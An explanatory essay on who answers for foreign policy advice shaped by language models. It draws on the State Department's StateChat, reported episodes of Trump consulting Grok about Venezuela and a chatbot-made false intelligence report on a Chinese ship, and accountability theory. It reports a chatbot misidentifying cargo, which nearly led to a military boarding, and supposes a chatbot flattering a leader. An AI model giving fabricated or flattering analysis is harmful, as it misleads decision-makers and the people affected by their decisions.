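# Responsibility for AI-Assisted Foreign Policy Analysis: Accountability, Bias, Auditing and Records

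## How does a language model come to shape foreign policy advice?

Foreign policy advice is the analysis and recommendations that officials prepare for the people who decide how a state will act towards other states, such as a foreign minister, president or cabinet. Most of this advice is written, and officials who rank well below the decision-makers do most of the writing. In recent years, some of these officials have begun to do part of the work with language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in response to a request. They usually use a model through an assistant, which combines the model with instructions, a document search and an interface. The prompt is whatever they type into the assistant or upload to it.

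The early uses were informal. *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025) quotes Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador-at-large for cyberspace, who in 2023 had ChatGPT write talking points for an international meeting in Spain and compared them with those from the State Department, the US foreign ministry. He called the two sets "qualitatively close enough to be scary". Three years later the department had its own assistant at nearly all of its posts abroad. If advice prepared with such a tool turns out badly, somebody has to answer for it, but it is not obvious who, because many people contributed to foreign policy advice even before the software arrived.

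### From the cable to the minister

Foreign policy advice usually starts at an embassy. Diplomats there meet officials, business people and activists, read the local press, and send what they learn to the capital in formal written reports called cables. *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, a page from the Technology Modernization Fund, the government fund that helped pay for the department's assistant, gives an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023. Nobody reads them all, but a desk officer in the capital, who follows one country from day to day, reads the cables relevant to that country alongside intelligence and news.

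When reading about events is not enough, the officer drafts a paper. Under the State Department's *Correspondence Handbook*, officers use an information memorandum to inform the Secretary of State (the American foreign minister) about an event or policy matter, and an action memorandum to request a decision. The action memorandum sets out the background, the options and a recommendation, normally in no more than two pages, and includes a line for the Secretary to approve or disapprove.

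Before the memorandum goes to senior officials, other offices have to approve it, a process called clearance that is set out in the State Department's *Action and Clearance Procedures*. The action office is responsible for the draft and decides, with input from the Secretary's secretariat, which other offices must clear it. It should include only those with a substantial interest. A clearing office concurs or dissents. If the offices cannot settle a dissent, the action office must present the proposal and the dissent together to someone senior to both offices. An officer clears by marking "ok" beside a name and an office on a page attached to the memorandum. When time is short, an officer who already knows the matter can clear by telephone without the full document. In an emergency, the action bureau may skip normal clearance, but it takes responsibility for doing so.

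Most of these paragraphs date from 2005 and 2009, and they assume a draft has human authors whom a clearing officer can call with questions. The clearance page records who approved the draft, but the procedures don't require the drafter to list the tools used or the clearing officer to state the basis for the approval.

A model can enter at almost every point along this path, even before the cable is written. Daniel Crocker, a former commercial diplomat, describes the "questionable practice" of translating news articles and sending them to Washington with a snippet of commentary, and would give that job to an AI agent. The desk officer would then receive a report that was partly a model's work. In the capital, the officer can use an AI assistant to search the archive, translate, summarise a month of cables and write the first draft. The NYU Center on International Cooperation points out that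 in diplomatic language "took note of" is neutral while "welcomed" implies endorsement, so a model's choice of verb determines the position a draft expresses unless someone changes it.

Later in the process, the officer can ask the assistant to list options or predict how the other government will react. Slunkin expects ministries to build software agents based on a counterpart's past positions and negotiating style, run thousands of simulated talks, and use the results to identify the best move. In one invented example of the output, mentioning a 1963 treaty and making two concessions raises the likelihood of a deal by 34 percent. Such a number would only summarize how the simulations came out, though it would look like a measurement of the other government.

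Search and summary may matter as much as any of these uses, though they seem the most innocent. Their omissions are harder to notice than a clumsy draft, because a reader of a summary cannot see the cable it left out, and nobody has to reject an option that never made the list. Mahvash Siddiqui, a US diplomat writing for the American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), wants a firm boundary around the human side of diplomacy. She would leave templates, cable formats and standardised reporting to AI, but she would also have it identify early indicators of instability, which is analysis. Even a cautious division of labour like hers gives a model a part in judging what is happening abroad.

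### The attaché case

In a fictional case, intruders break into an interior ministry's computer network, and the country's security service attributes the intrusion, with moderate confidence, to a neighbouring state. The foreign minister wants advice by evening on whether to expel the military attaché at the neighbour's embassy. A desk officer uploads the security service's short assessment to the foreign ministry's AI assistant and asks whether to expel the attaché and how the neighbour would respond.

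The assistant searches the ministry's cables and produces a page with three options: a formal protest, expulsion, and expulsion with sanctions. It recommends expulsion and predicts that the neighbour will expel one diplomat in reply and take no further action. The officer rewrites the opening, drops the sanctions option as unrealistic and turns the rest into an action memorandum. The legal department and then the office for cyber policy clear the memorandum without seeing the exchange with the assistant. That evening the minister receives the two-page memorandum, which recommends expulsion.

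### What determines the answer

The model received much more text than the officer's one question, and most of what determined its reply was in place before the officer began typing. *AI for Diplomats*, a primer from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes most of the layers that shape a reply.

Training data comes first. In pretraining, the model processes billions of words and learns to predict the next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. What the model can produce about the neighbouring state depends on what people had written about that state, in which languages and how often, by the data's cutoff date. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts how the model behaves. Developers show the model many examples of good answers, then people judge competing answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer. If the judges preferred decisive answers to hedged ones,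 the model would pick up that preference at this stage.

When the officer presses "send", the software combines the remaining layers into a single block of text. The block begins with the system prompt, a set of instructions from the supplier or the ministry that the user usually does not see. These can cover the assistant's role, safety limits and tone, as well as the institution's policies. The earlier messages in the conversation come next. The software resends them each time because the model does not remember them, so an hour spent discussing the neighbour's hostility becomes part of the input to the next answer. Retrieval adds passages from the archive that seem to match the question. If the search misses the cable on how the neighbour behaved after the last expulsion, the model has to answer without it. The officer's new message comes at the end of the block.

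The last layer is chance. For each possible next token *i* the model computes a score *z*ᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities,

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

and draws one token at random according to them. *T* is a setting with the name "temperature". Suppose that at the word on which the recommendation turns only two tokens are in play, and that at *T* = 1 "expel" has a probability of 70 percent and "protest" 30 percent. Lowering *T* to 0.5 makes the split about 84 to 16, and raising it to 2 makes it about 60 to 40. As *T* approaches zero the software takes "expel" practically every time. At *T* = 1, then, roughly three in ten officers with the same question and the same documents would get a draft that recommends a protest. The reasons that follow would probably support a protest too, because each chosen token becomes input for the next. Real answers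 spread the choice over many words, so the odds are harder to work out, but an officer who asks once still sees one draw.

| Layer | Who controls it | What the desk officer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The company that builds the model | Whatever the company publishes |
| Fine-tuning | The same company; sometimes the ministry or a contractor adds more | Whatever they publish |
| System prompt | The supplier and the ministry's technical staff | Usually nothing |
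| Retrieval | The technical staff, who choose the archives and the search method | The documents it found, if the assistant lists them |
| Prompt | The officer | All of it |
| Random sampling | Whoever configures the assistant sets the temperature; nobody chooses the draw | One answer out of many possible ones |

There may also be filters outside the model that block certain inputs, redact sensitive strings or enforce logging rules, and these belong to the ministry or its supplier as well. The desk officer, whose office is responsible for the draft, fully controls one of the six layers.

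### StateChat and its users

StateChat, which the State Department launched in 2024, is the best documented AI assistant in any foreign ministry. The *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026), the department's guide for other agencies, describes how it grew. Funding from the Technology Modernization Fund began in May 2024, and about 150 people tried a first version that allowed each user a single conversation, deleted it after 24 hours and had no connection to the department's other systems. The testers soon showed that they needed to upload documents and access the department's own data. The number of users rose to 8,000 over the five months of the next trial.

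The department also spent about a year obtaining a high-level security authorisation, which made StateChat relevant to policy work by allowing it to draw on cables, internal reports and shared files. However, Nextgov/FCW's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026) describes a chatbot for sensitive but not classified information. An American desk officer with the attaché problem could not upload a classified report on who was behind the intrusion, and might ask the question without the most important evidence.

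By June 2026, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, StateChat had more than 62,000 users and had reached 98 percent of US diplomatic posts. How heavily they use it is less clear. The Technology Modernization Fund reports that users save an average of two hours a week, which would come to 124,000 hours a week for 62,000 people. Yet the fund also reports savings of 20,000 hours a week across the top uses, and it projects nearly 2 million hours for the whole of 2026, which is under 40,000 a week. Either a minority of users account for most of the saving or the figures measure different things. The figures come from a funder with an interest in good results, and they measure time saved. Nobody has published a count of the recommendations that StateChat helped to write.

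The State Department also uses StateChat for tasks far from policy. Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI to help staff job panels* (2025) describes a plan to use StateChat, which then ran on technology from Palantir and Microsoft, to help pick members of promotion panels. Briefly's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* reports that the underlying model has since changed from Anthropic's Claude to OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

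The evidence on how diplomats themselves use such tools is mostly anecdotal. *Leading from the Edge* (Kruchoski, 2026), published in The Foreign Service Journal, passes on an account of one officer who used three AI systems to analyse reactions to a major policy speech, synthesise cable traffic and draft strategic recommendations, fitting several days of work into an afternoon. One person thus covered most of the path from cable to memorandum. Kruchoski, a former senior State Department official who now works for a consultancy that helps organisations adopt new technology, is an enthusiast, but the article also describes the tools in its examples as "not for high-stakes use". That description is hard to reconcile with the officer's account unless the strategic recommendations concerned something minor. The article's more typical suggestions are meeting preparation, talking points and cable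 summaries. It also warns that when official tools fall short, staff turn to personal devices and consumer accounts, where the department has no control over any of the layers.

*How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*, a sponsored Nextgov/FCW page from October 2026, reports that roughly 55,000 of these users have been trained, but adds that employees still need to understand when to question an answer. The department plans to move on to systems that MeriTalk describes as coordinating several specialised AI agents through a complex task. These systems could search, summarise and draft in sequence without an officer reading anything between steps.

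Other ministries have disclosed much less about AI in policy advice. Britain's Foreign Office has a tool that uses a language model to draft replies to routine consular emails, such as those about lost passports, which officers then approve or edit. In 2024, Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced an AI-generated spokesperson, Victoria Shi, to deliver statements on consular matters. Slunkin describes both systems, which serve citizens abroad rather than the minister. The evidence on policy advice is therefore mostly American, and it may not apply to ministries with smaller staffs or looser clearance rules.

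### Accountability, traceability and algorithmic integrity

The most widely used definition of accountability comes from the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens, who in 2007 described it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A foreign minister answering to a parliamentary committee fits this definition, and so does a desk officer answering to a head of department. An official who feels responsible but whom nobody is in a position to question is not accountable in this sense.

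Traceability is the ability to reconstruct who and what contributed to a recommendation, and how. In the attaché case, it would mean being able to find out whether the prediction of a single expulsion in reply came from an embassy cable, the model's training or the officer. Traceability and accountability can each exist without the other. A complete log may exist that nobody with power over the people involved ever reads, and a minister can resign over advice whose origin no one manages to establish.

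Algorithmic integrity, a less settled term, means here that an assistant does what its institution believes it does, without undisclosed aims, unknown leanings or unrecorded changes. This is separate from whether its advice is right. If the supplier had changed the system prompt a week before the intrusion to make answers firmer, without telling the ministry, the advice to expel the attaché might still have been sound, but the ministry would have been relying on a version of the assistant it had not approved.

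## What has happened when chatbots fed into sensitive decisions?

The attaché case is invented, but in the autumn of 2026 American journalists reported two real episodes in which a chatbot's output reached people deciding on the use of force. In one, the president himself asked the questions. In the other, a military analyst used a chatbot to prepare an intelligence report, and the people who began to act on it apparently did not know a chatbot had been used. The central facts of both episodes come from unnamed officials, so much remains uncertain, including some details that matter for deciding who was at fault.

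### Trump, Grok and Venezuela

In December 2025, Donald Trump spent hours asking the chatbot Grok about his presidency and legacy during an Oval Office meeting with its owner, Elon Musk, according to *What Trump Has Built*, a TIME magazine profile of Trump (Cortellessa, 2026). The meeting had stayed out of the news for ten months. One of Trump's questions was how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. US forces were by then firing missiles at Venezuelan boats that Trump alleged were smuggling drugs.

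According to a passage reprinted in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026), an official who was present said Grok's answer described Maduro as a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and predicted that many Venezuelans would likely celebrate his downfall. The next month, Trump ordered the mission to seize Maduro, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials said Trump "came away thinking Grok was ingenious".

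AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) points out that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. The missile strikes were already under way when Trump asked Grok. A TechCrunch headline described Grok as encouraging Trump to capture Maduro, but the answer that the official described predicted public feeling and recommended nothing. The conversation may have changed nothing, or it may have made Trump more confident in an existing plan. The public account doesn't settle which, because it doesn't cover what Trump intended before the meeting or what advisers had already told him.

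The question was also narrow. "Many" Venezuelans could celebrate while many others took up arms, and a forecast of the public mood doesn't cover who would govern afterwards, what the army would do or how neighbouring countries would respond. Officials write action memorandums, with options and recorded dissents, partly to make decision-makers consider such questions. Trump presumably had other advice, since a mission of this kind takes many people to plan. But there is no sign that anyone in the government had the chance to correct or add to what Grok produced.

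Whether the answer proved right depends on who was celebrating. TIME's passage mentions celebrations in the streets but not where they took place. In a letter to Trump about the affair, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) refer to exiled Venezuelans in the United States, whose reaction is weak evidence of the mood in Caracas.

Even a clear success would have been a poor reason to call the chatbot ingenious. Suppose a well-informed forecaster predicts celebrations nine times out of ten when they are coming, and a flatterer predicts them every time because the person asking hopes for them. If the crowds then appear, a correct prediction counts slightly in favour of the flatterer, by 10 to 9. Nothing reported shows that Grok was flattering Trump, but only a question with an unwelcome true answer could have distinguished flattery from good forecasting, and on the official's account this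 was not one.

### The Democrats' letter and the White House reply

In the letter, dated 28 October 2026, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight Committees, asked Trump "whether you have actually been soliciting advice" from Grok to carry out official duties. They also insisted that the White House must keep the prompts and answers, a legal claim discussed in a later section, and requested a briefing by 11 November. According to AFP, they wanted the briefing to cover the president's use of AI, security safeguards, limits on entering classified information, and whether outside companies could access the conversations.

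The White House did not immediately respond to AFP. An official told Politico that the administration preserves all records required by law. As reported, the official neither confirmed nor denied that the conversation took place, and did not say whether a president should consult a chatbot about capturing a foreign leader. Raskin and Garcia belonged to the minority party, so they could ask for a briefing but could not compel one. Both were in line to chair their committees if the Democrats won the House in the November elections, according to *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026).

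Raskin and Garcia's letter is partisan, was published days before an election, and contains arguments of varying quality. They write that Trump consulted Grok "but not Congress" about Venezuela. That complaint concerns the power to declare war and would stand if Grok did not exist. Their argument that a chatbot's owner can change what it produces is stronger. They cite an example from 2025, when Musk altered Grok to stop it from giving "politically correct" answers and it went on to praise Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler". The example shows that an owner's changes can alter a model's output greatly in a short time, but not that anyone had tuned the answer about Maduro, whom many people besides Musk considered unpopular.

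Raskin and Garcia's security argument has some force, because a question can reveal as much as an answer. Anyone who read the prompt in December would have learned that the president was thinking about capturing Maduro. They cite a US soldier, charged in April 2026, who allegedly used classified information to bet on Maduro's removal, which gives some idea of how valuable advance knowledge was. They also stress Musk's business interests in China, an ally of Maduro's. But Musk was in the Oval Office for the meeting, so he may not have needed server access to learn what Trump was asking. The broader worry is that the company's staff, its contractors or anyone who had broken into its systems could have read the prompt. How serious that risk was depends on which version of Grok Trump used and on what terms. Neither those details nor a transcript is public.

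### The Chinese ship

The letter also mentions a Chinese ship as an example of how AI errors can bring a country close to war. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military with the claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN first reported the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), citing four people familiar with it.

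*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), published by the shipping news site gCaptain, gives the fullest account of how the report came about. An analyst at a special operations command queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The system reportedly combined publicly available information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and identified the cargo as weapons components. The analyst went back to AI to write up this conclusion in the usual format for intelligence reports. After that report went out, the military began to plan an interception.

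The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. A colleague who saw the claim in a chatbot's answer might have asked where it came from. Giving it the headings and phrasing of an ordinary intelligence product added no evidence but hid how little there was, so readers had no visible reason to treat it differently from other intelligence products.

Officials discovered the error just before the operation was due to begin, according to CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. One of them and a third source said that military aircraft were already in the air. When officials looked more closely at the report, they found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the material on board. They called off the interception.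 One source described the report as "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

"Almost started a war" is one person's judgement. Boarding a Chinese vessel would have been a serious act, but foreign policy analysts disagree about questions like whether China would have responded with force, a protest or something in between. The claim that the operation was close to happening is better supported, since three of the four sources between them described the boarding party and the aircraft.

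*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying or where it was bound. Without knowing the real cargo, readers cannot tell what kind of mistake the chatbot made. It may have hallucinated, meaning it produced a detail with no basis in the documents. It may have misread an ambiguous entry, such as a machine part with both civilian and nuclear uses. Or the intercepted messages may have been misleading, in which case a careful human could have reached the same conclusion. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes the technology site Ars Technica's description of the case as one of "a hallucinating AI". That explanation is plausible, but CNN's sources did not establish it.

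Human analysts have made a very similar mistake without a chatbot. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, and an inspection in a Saudi port found none. So the ship report alone is not evidence that chatbots make such errors more common, though it does show how little work it now takes to produce one that looks finished.

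The other gap is the type of chatbot. Feng reports that CNN could not establish whether it was a commercial product or a government system. If it was a government system with approved access to intercepts, the failure was in the checking. If the analyst had put secret intelligence into a commercial service, there was also a security breach, and more people would have something to explain.

### What officials answered for

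Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for the ship report. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency whose story The Straits Times carried. Later on the day of publication, the Pentagon declared its commitment to "rigorous verification" of intelligence and to the "responsible integration of emerging technologies", according to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026).

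Officials caught the mistake before anyone boarded the ship, but only after the report had circulated and aircraft had taken off, which is later than a rigorous process should catch it. A possible reason, according to Schuler's summary of CNN's reporting, is that different parts of the military and the intelligence services use different AI systems with different safety procedures, and no single standard exists for verifying their output. The Pentagon's own principles require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also published a strategy to speed up adoption, promising to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Requiring a second reader for every AI-assisted report would be such a barrier, but it would have been useful in the spring.

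Schuler, Feng, Slashdot, the agency report in The Straits Times and the Democrats' letter all go back to CNN and its four sources for the ship story, so the repetition doesn't make it better confirmed. The letter, from Raskin and Garcia, is an official document, but it adds no information of its own about the ship.

They describe another case less carefully. Citing Bloomberg, they write that "overreliance on artificial-intelligence technology" contributed to a US strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed at least 123 children. A page later, they ask whether the children died because of "the faulty advice of an AI chatbot". But the phrase they quote from Bloomberg does not mention a chatbot, and software that helps select targets is different from a chatbot that answers questions. AFP notes that neither the school strike nor the ship incident establishes that Grok played any role.

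### Three different failures

Suppose the advice on the military attaché turned out badly. The assistant might have misreported a cable, so that the minister read about a precedent that never happened. Or the memorandum might have been accurate, but the minister set it aside after asking a chatbot on a phone whether expulsion would be popular. Or the minister might have followed accurate advice, but the desk officer had let the legal department believe that a person did all the analysis. These failures have different causes and call for different remedies, but critics tend to treat them all as one problem of "relying on AI".

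The ship report carried a false claim up the chain. In principle, someone with access to the manifest and the intercepts could check the claim against them. But each reader further up has less access to the evidence and more reason to assume that somebody else has checked it. The best place to catch a false claim is therefore near the bottom, before it is put into a standard format and distributed. A later section covers how well people check in practice.

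Grok's answer to Trump's question lacked a process around it. No desk officer supplied the background, no other department could dissent, and apparently nobody had to show the exchange to the people planning the mission. Checking facts would not have helped much, since Maduro may well have been as unpopular as the answer suggested.

Leaders have always asked outsiders such as friends, donors and journalists for their opinions, and no president has to take advice only through official channels. That is some reason to worry less about a leader consulting a chatbot, whose summary of common opinion may even be more balanced than the view of a friend with a grudge. But a congressional committee can find the friend and ask what was said and why. With a chatbot, the committee has only the text, if someone kept it, and even the person who asked could not see the training, instructions and chance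 that produced it. How much this matters depends on whether the outside opinion replaced official advice or added to it, and in the Venezuelan case nobody outside the administration knows.

Both episodes involved undisclosed use of AI. The officials planning the interception learned that AI had helped to produce the report only when they investigated it, and the public learned of the Grok conversation from a magazine. Nondisclosure is a failure even when the output is correct, because readers who don't know how a claim was produced can't judge how far to trust it. It would be worse for an official who is asked directly to wrongly deny that a model was involved, because that also misleads whoever is supposed to hold the government to account. The White House's reported reply stops short of a denial, and the Pentagon's quoted words are about its standards.

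A general disclosure that AI was used may not help much. The State Department alone has tens of thousands of StateChat users, so a line reading "prepared with the help of AI" could soon appear on nearly every document, and readers would stop noticing it. Such a line might have changed nothing on the ship report. But a note that a chatbot had identified the cargo, and that nobody had yet checked this against the manifest, would have given the planners a specific reason to look before the aircraft took off.

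## Who is accountable when a model shapes a recommendation?

Nobody came forward to answer for the report on the Chinese ship, although several people must have contributed to it. Advice that goes through clearance also has many contributors, and using an AI assistant adds the staff who run it and the company that trained its model. The model cannot be accountable in Bovens's sense. A committee could question it, but it would generate new text rather than testify about how it produced the earlier text, and it has no career or money to lose.

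That leaves at least eight candidates, each with control over a different part of the result.

| Candidate | What they control | A fair question to put to them |
|---|---|---|
| The official who prompts | The question, the uploads and what goes into the draft | Which of these claims did you check, and against what? |
| The officials who clear the draft | Their own approval | What did your "ok" cover? |
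| The head of mission (usually an ambassador) | The embassy's reporting | Did your staff learn this first-hand or from a summary of the press? |
| The owner of the assistant within the ministry | The ministry's instructions to the model, the archives and the search | What did you change last month, and whom did you tell? |
| The chief AI officer | Which assistants staff may use, and for what work | What evidence did you have that it could predict foreign reactions? |
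| The supplier | Training and most of the fine-tuning | Which faults did you know about and not disclose? |
| The minister | The decision | Why did you act on this advice? |
| The state | Its conduct towards other states | Did you break an obligation to us, and how will you repair the damage? |

Since 2024, US federal agencies have had to appoint a chief AI officer, who oversees the use of AI across the whole agency. The ambassador is on the list because a US embassy's cables traditionally go out under the ambassador's name, whoever wrote them. Diplomats have long answered for text they did not write, so answering for a machine's draft is not entirely new to them.

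### Many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this difficulty "the problem of many hands". When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, and Thompson argues that both distort the meaning of responsibility. In the attaché case, blaming the top would make the foreign minister guilty of a desk officer's misreading, while blaming the whole ministry would make the lawyer who cleared the memorandum as guilty as the officer who wrote it.

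Thompson's alternative is to ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome and could have acted otherwise, two tests that *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) sets out in more detail. On the standard causal test, a person is a cause if the outcome would not have happened but for something they did or failed to do. This excuses too many people in a large organisation, where officials can often say that a colleague would have done the same. If that excuse works for one official, it works for all of them, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore also counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. Under this test, a desk officer cannot escape responsibility by pointing out that anyone else on the desk would have pasted in the same paragraph.

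The other test concerns ignorance and compulsion. Ignorance excuses an official only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Officials can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if a competent person would have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. An officer who has completed a ministry's AI training can hardly claim not to have known that a model might misreport a document, even if nobody could have predicted which one. Compulsion rarely excuses an official completely either. An official with a deadline that evening may not have time to check every claim, but can still mark the unchecked ones.

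Thompson also wants to specify precisely what a person is responsible for. A desk officer can be blamed for a false sentence on page one, but a crisis with a neighbouring country is too large an outcome to attribute to that officer. Thompson admits that this approach has a limit, because even after investigators have given each official a fair share of the blame, the harm may still be far greater than the sum of the shares.

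### Does a responsibility gap exist?

These tests depend on finding a person who could have acted differently. The term "responsibility gap" comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which concerns machines whose behaviour may leave no such person. Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do. For example, someone who burns down a house with a working candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

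No manual can fully describe how a machine that learns will behave. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the building's managers did not order it. Matthias argues that blaming either would be unjust, so the older ways of assigning responsibility do not cover such cases.

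Language models fit part of this description. A supplier can publish error rates but cannot list in advance what its model will produce about a military attaché. Carnegie Council's *AI accountability* raises the same concern about diplomacy, because companies often keep the details of their models private, which makes it hard to find the cause of a harmful output and hold the right people to account. Matthias, however, was most worried about machines that keep learning while in use. The model inside a ministry's assistant normally stays fixed between updates, so staff can at least test the version they have.

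One remedy is to have an expert check every output and take responsibility for it. Matthias rejects this in a footnote for a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist, because with enough experts nobody would need the program. Foreign ministries, however, are full of experts and use AI assistants to save them time. An officer can check a page of advice that cites one cable by opening the cable, which mostly closes the responsibility gap for that task. But an officer could not check a summary of a month's cables for omissions, because at the State Department's 2023 rate it would cover about 190,000 of them. Matthias's point that supervision fails when the machine has more information than its supervisor still applies to such summaries.

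Some philosophers deny that there is a gap. One reply is that control over whether to use a machine matters more than control over its individual outputs. Doctors cannot predict which patient will react badly to a drug, but they are responsible for prescribing it without a warning. Matthias partly concedes this in another footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without advertising their dangers. Another reply, which fits the table above fairly well, is that AI leaves too many responsible people rather than too few, and that the hard part is working out each person's share.

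The replies do not cover every case. A wrong claim might get through even if everyone takes reasonable care. Nobody then deserves blame, as when a technician on Earth loses a remotely steered Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, another of Matthias's examples. People already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault. But a blameless minister can still owe parliament an explanation, and for advice, being unable to give one is the more serious gap. An official who cannot see why an assistant recommended expulsion can accept blame for the advice but cannot explain it. In The Irish Times (2023), Matthias said that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, which suggests that part of the difficulty is a lack of power to hold the right people to account.

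### The moral crumple zone

Even when several people are responsible, the wrong one may get the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the nearest human can be blamed for a system that they barely controlled. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it.

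Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. The operators had made errors, but they were working with wrong information, at a plant whose managers had known for weeks about a recurring blockage and had kept the reactor running.

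A desk officer could end up in the same position. Investigators would find the officer's name on the memorandum in the file on the attaché, but no record of the system prompt, the search settings or the supplier's last update. The journalist Kelsey Atherton also warns, in The Foreign Service Journal's *At the Intersection of AI and Foreign Policy*, that AI's authoritative tone may lead diplomats and defence attachés to think their information is better than it is.

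The comparison is imperfect because the operators at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments and alarms going off, whereas the officer had several hours and a working link to the archive. Someone who could easily have opened the decisive document and chose not to is not a crumple zone. Elish also chose famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so the cases show that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

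Blame can also shift from the person to the machine. Atherton describes AI in weapons targeting as a "permission structure" that lets people do what they might otherwise have had to justify, and an assistant could serve the same purpose in a ministry. If the assistant recommends a protest three times in ten, as in the earlier example, an officer who privately prefers a protest and asks four times has a 76 percent chance of getting at least one answer in favour of it (1 − 0.7⁴). The officer can then delete the other answers and present that one as the result of the analysis. Only a record of all four attempts would reveal how much control the officer had.

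### Responsibility of the person who signs

One position is that whoever signs a document answers for what is in it, whether or not an AI assistant helped produce it. Critics underrate this position. The signer is often the only person who has seen the question put to the assistant, its answer and the finished draft, and can always refuse to send the document. The rule is easy to understand, and it gives the person best placed to check the document a reason to do so. It also matches how ministries treat other sources, since an officer who copied a false claim from a newspaper could not pass the blame to the newspaper.

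The UK Ministry of Defence appears to work largely in this way. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported in November that a freedom of information request found that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. As the title says, the ministry does not centrally track AI use in policy documents, though individual teams may still keep their own notes.

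The Ministry of Defence says its principal policy on the safe and responsible adoption of AI is JSP 936, first published in 2024. It also has Responsible AI Senior Officers, and the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises their work. These officers have duties for AI across the department, but whoever used the tool is responsible for verifying a particular claim.

A central count of AI use would not necessarily be worth much. Once AI is part of the word processor, "use" could mean anything from fixing commas to writing the recommendation, and nobody expects staff to report each internet search. The main problem with leaving everything to individuals is that even careful officials cannot see patterns across the institution. Suppose each of 200 officials finds one source invented by the assistant in a year and quietly corrects it. Nobody knows that it has happened 200 times, so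 nobody asks the supplier to fix the fault or goes back through papers in which an official missed it.

It may also be unfair to make the signer answer for layers of the system that other people control. Staff who expect to take all the blame have a reason to hide that they used the assistant, which makes the patterns even harder to find. The value of a duty to check also depends on how well people check, which experiments discussed in a later section have measured.

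### Responsibility of the institution

Officials do not usually choose their AI assistant. In June 2026, Seema Malhotra, a British Foreign Office minister, received a parliamentary question about the use of several AI tools, including Grok. She replied that the department had cleared only Microsoft Copilot, and had approved it for all staff (Parallel Parliament, *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, 2026). A ministry that makes this choice also decides which archives the assistant can search, how much training staff get and how many memoranda an officer must produce in a day. If those decisions make errors likely, it seems odd to blame each error on one officer. The ministry can also correct a fault for all staff, which an individual user cannot do.

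The objection is that an institution acts only through its members. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, points out that if only the organisation is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each did. The commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks, for example, deliberately avoided blaming individuals and spoke of a "failure of imagination". According to Thompson, this weakened its proposals, because nobody could tell from the report who had failed to share information or which post needed redesigning. A finding that "the ministry relied too heavily on AI" would be useless for the same reason. A leader who publicly "takes responsibility" may not help either, since such leaders seldom suffer much and the gesture often ends the search for what went wrong.

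Thompson's solution is to make particular people responsible for the organisation's design. An investigation first separates individual mistakes from structural defects. The organisation then appoints overseers to monitor the structure and change it, or recommend changes. If the defect causes harm again because the overseers neglected it, they are answerable, however many people were involved in the final error. For an AI assistant, this could mean that a named official must review reported errors every month and has the power to withdraw the tool from a type of work. Thompson wants overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, but concedes that these qualities are hard to combine, because the people who know an organisation best tend to depend on it and have friends there.

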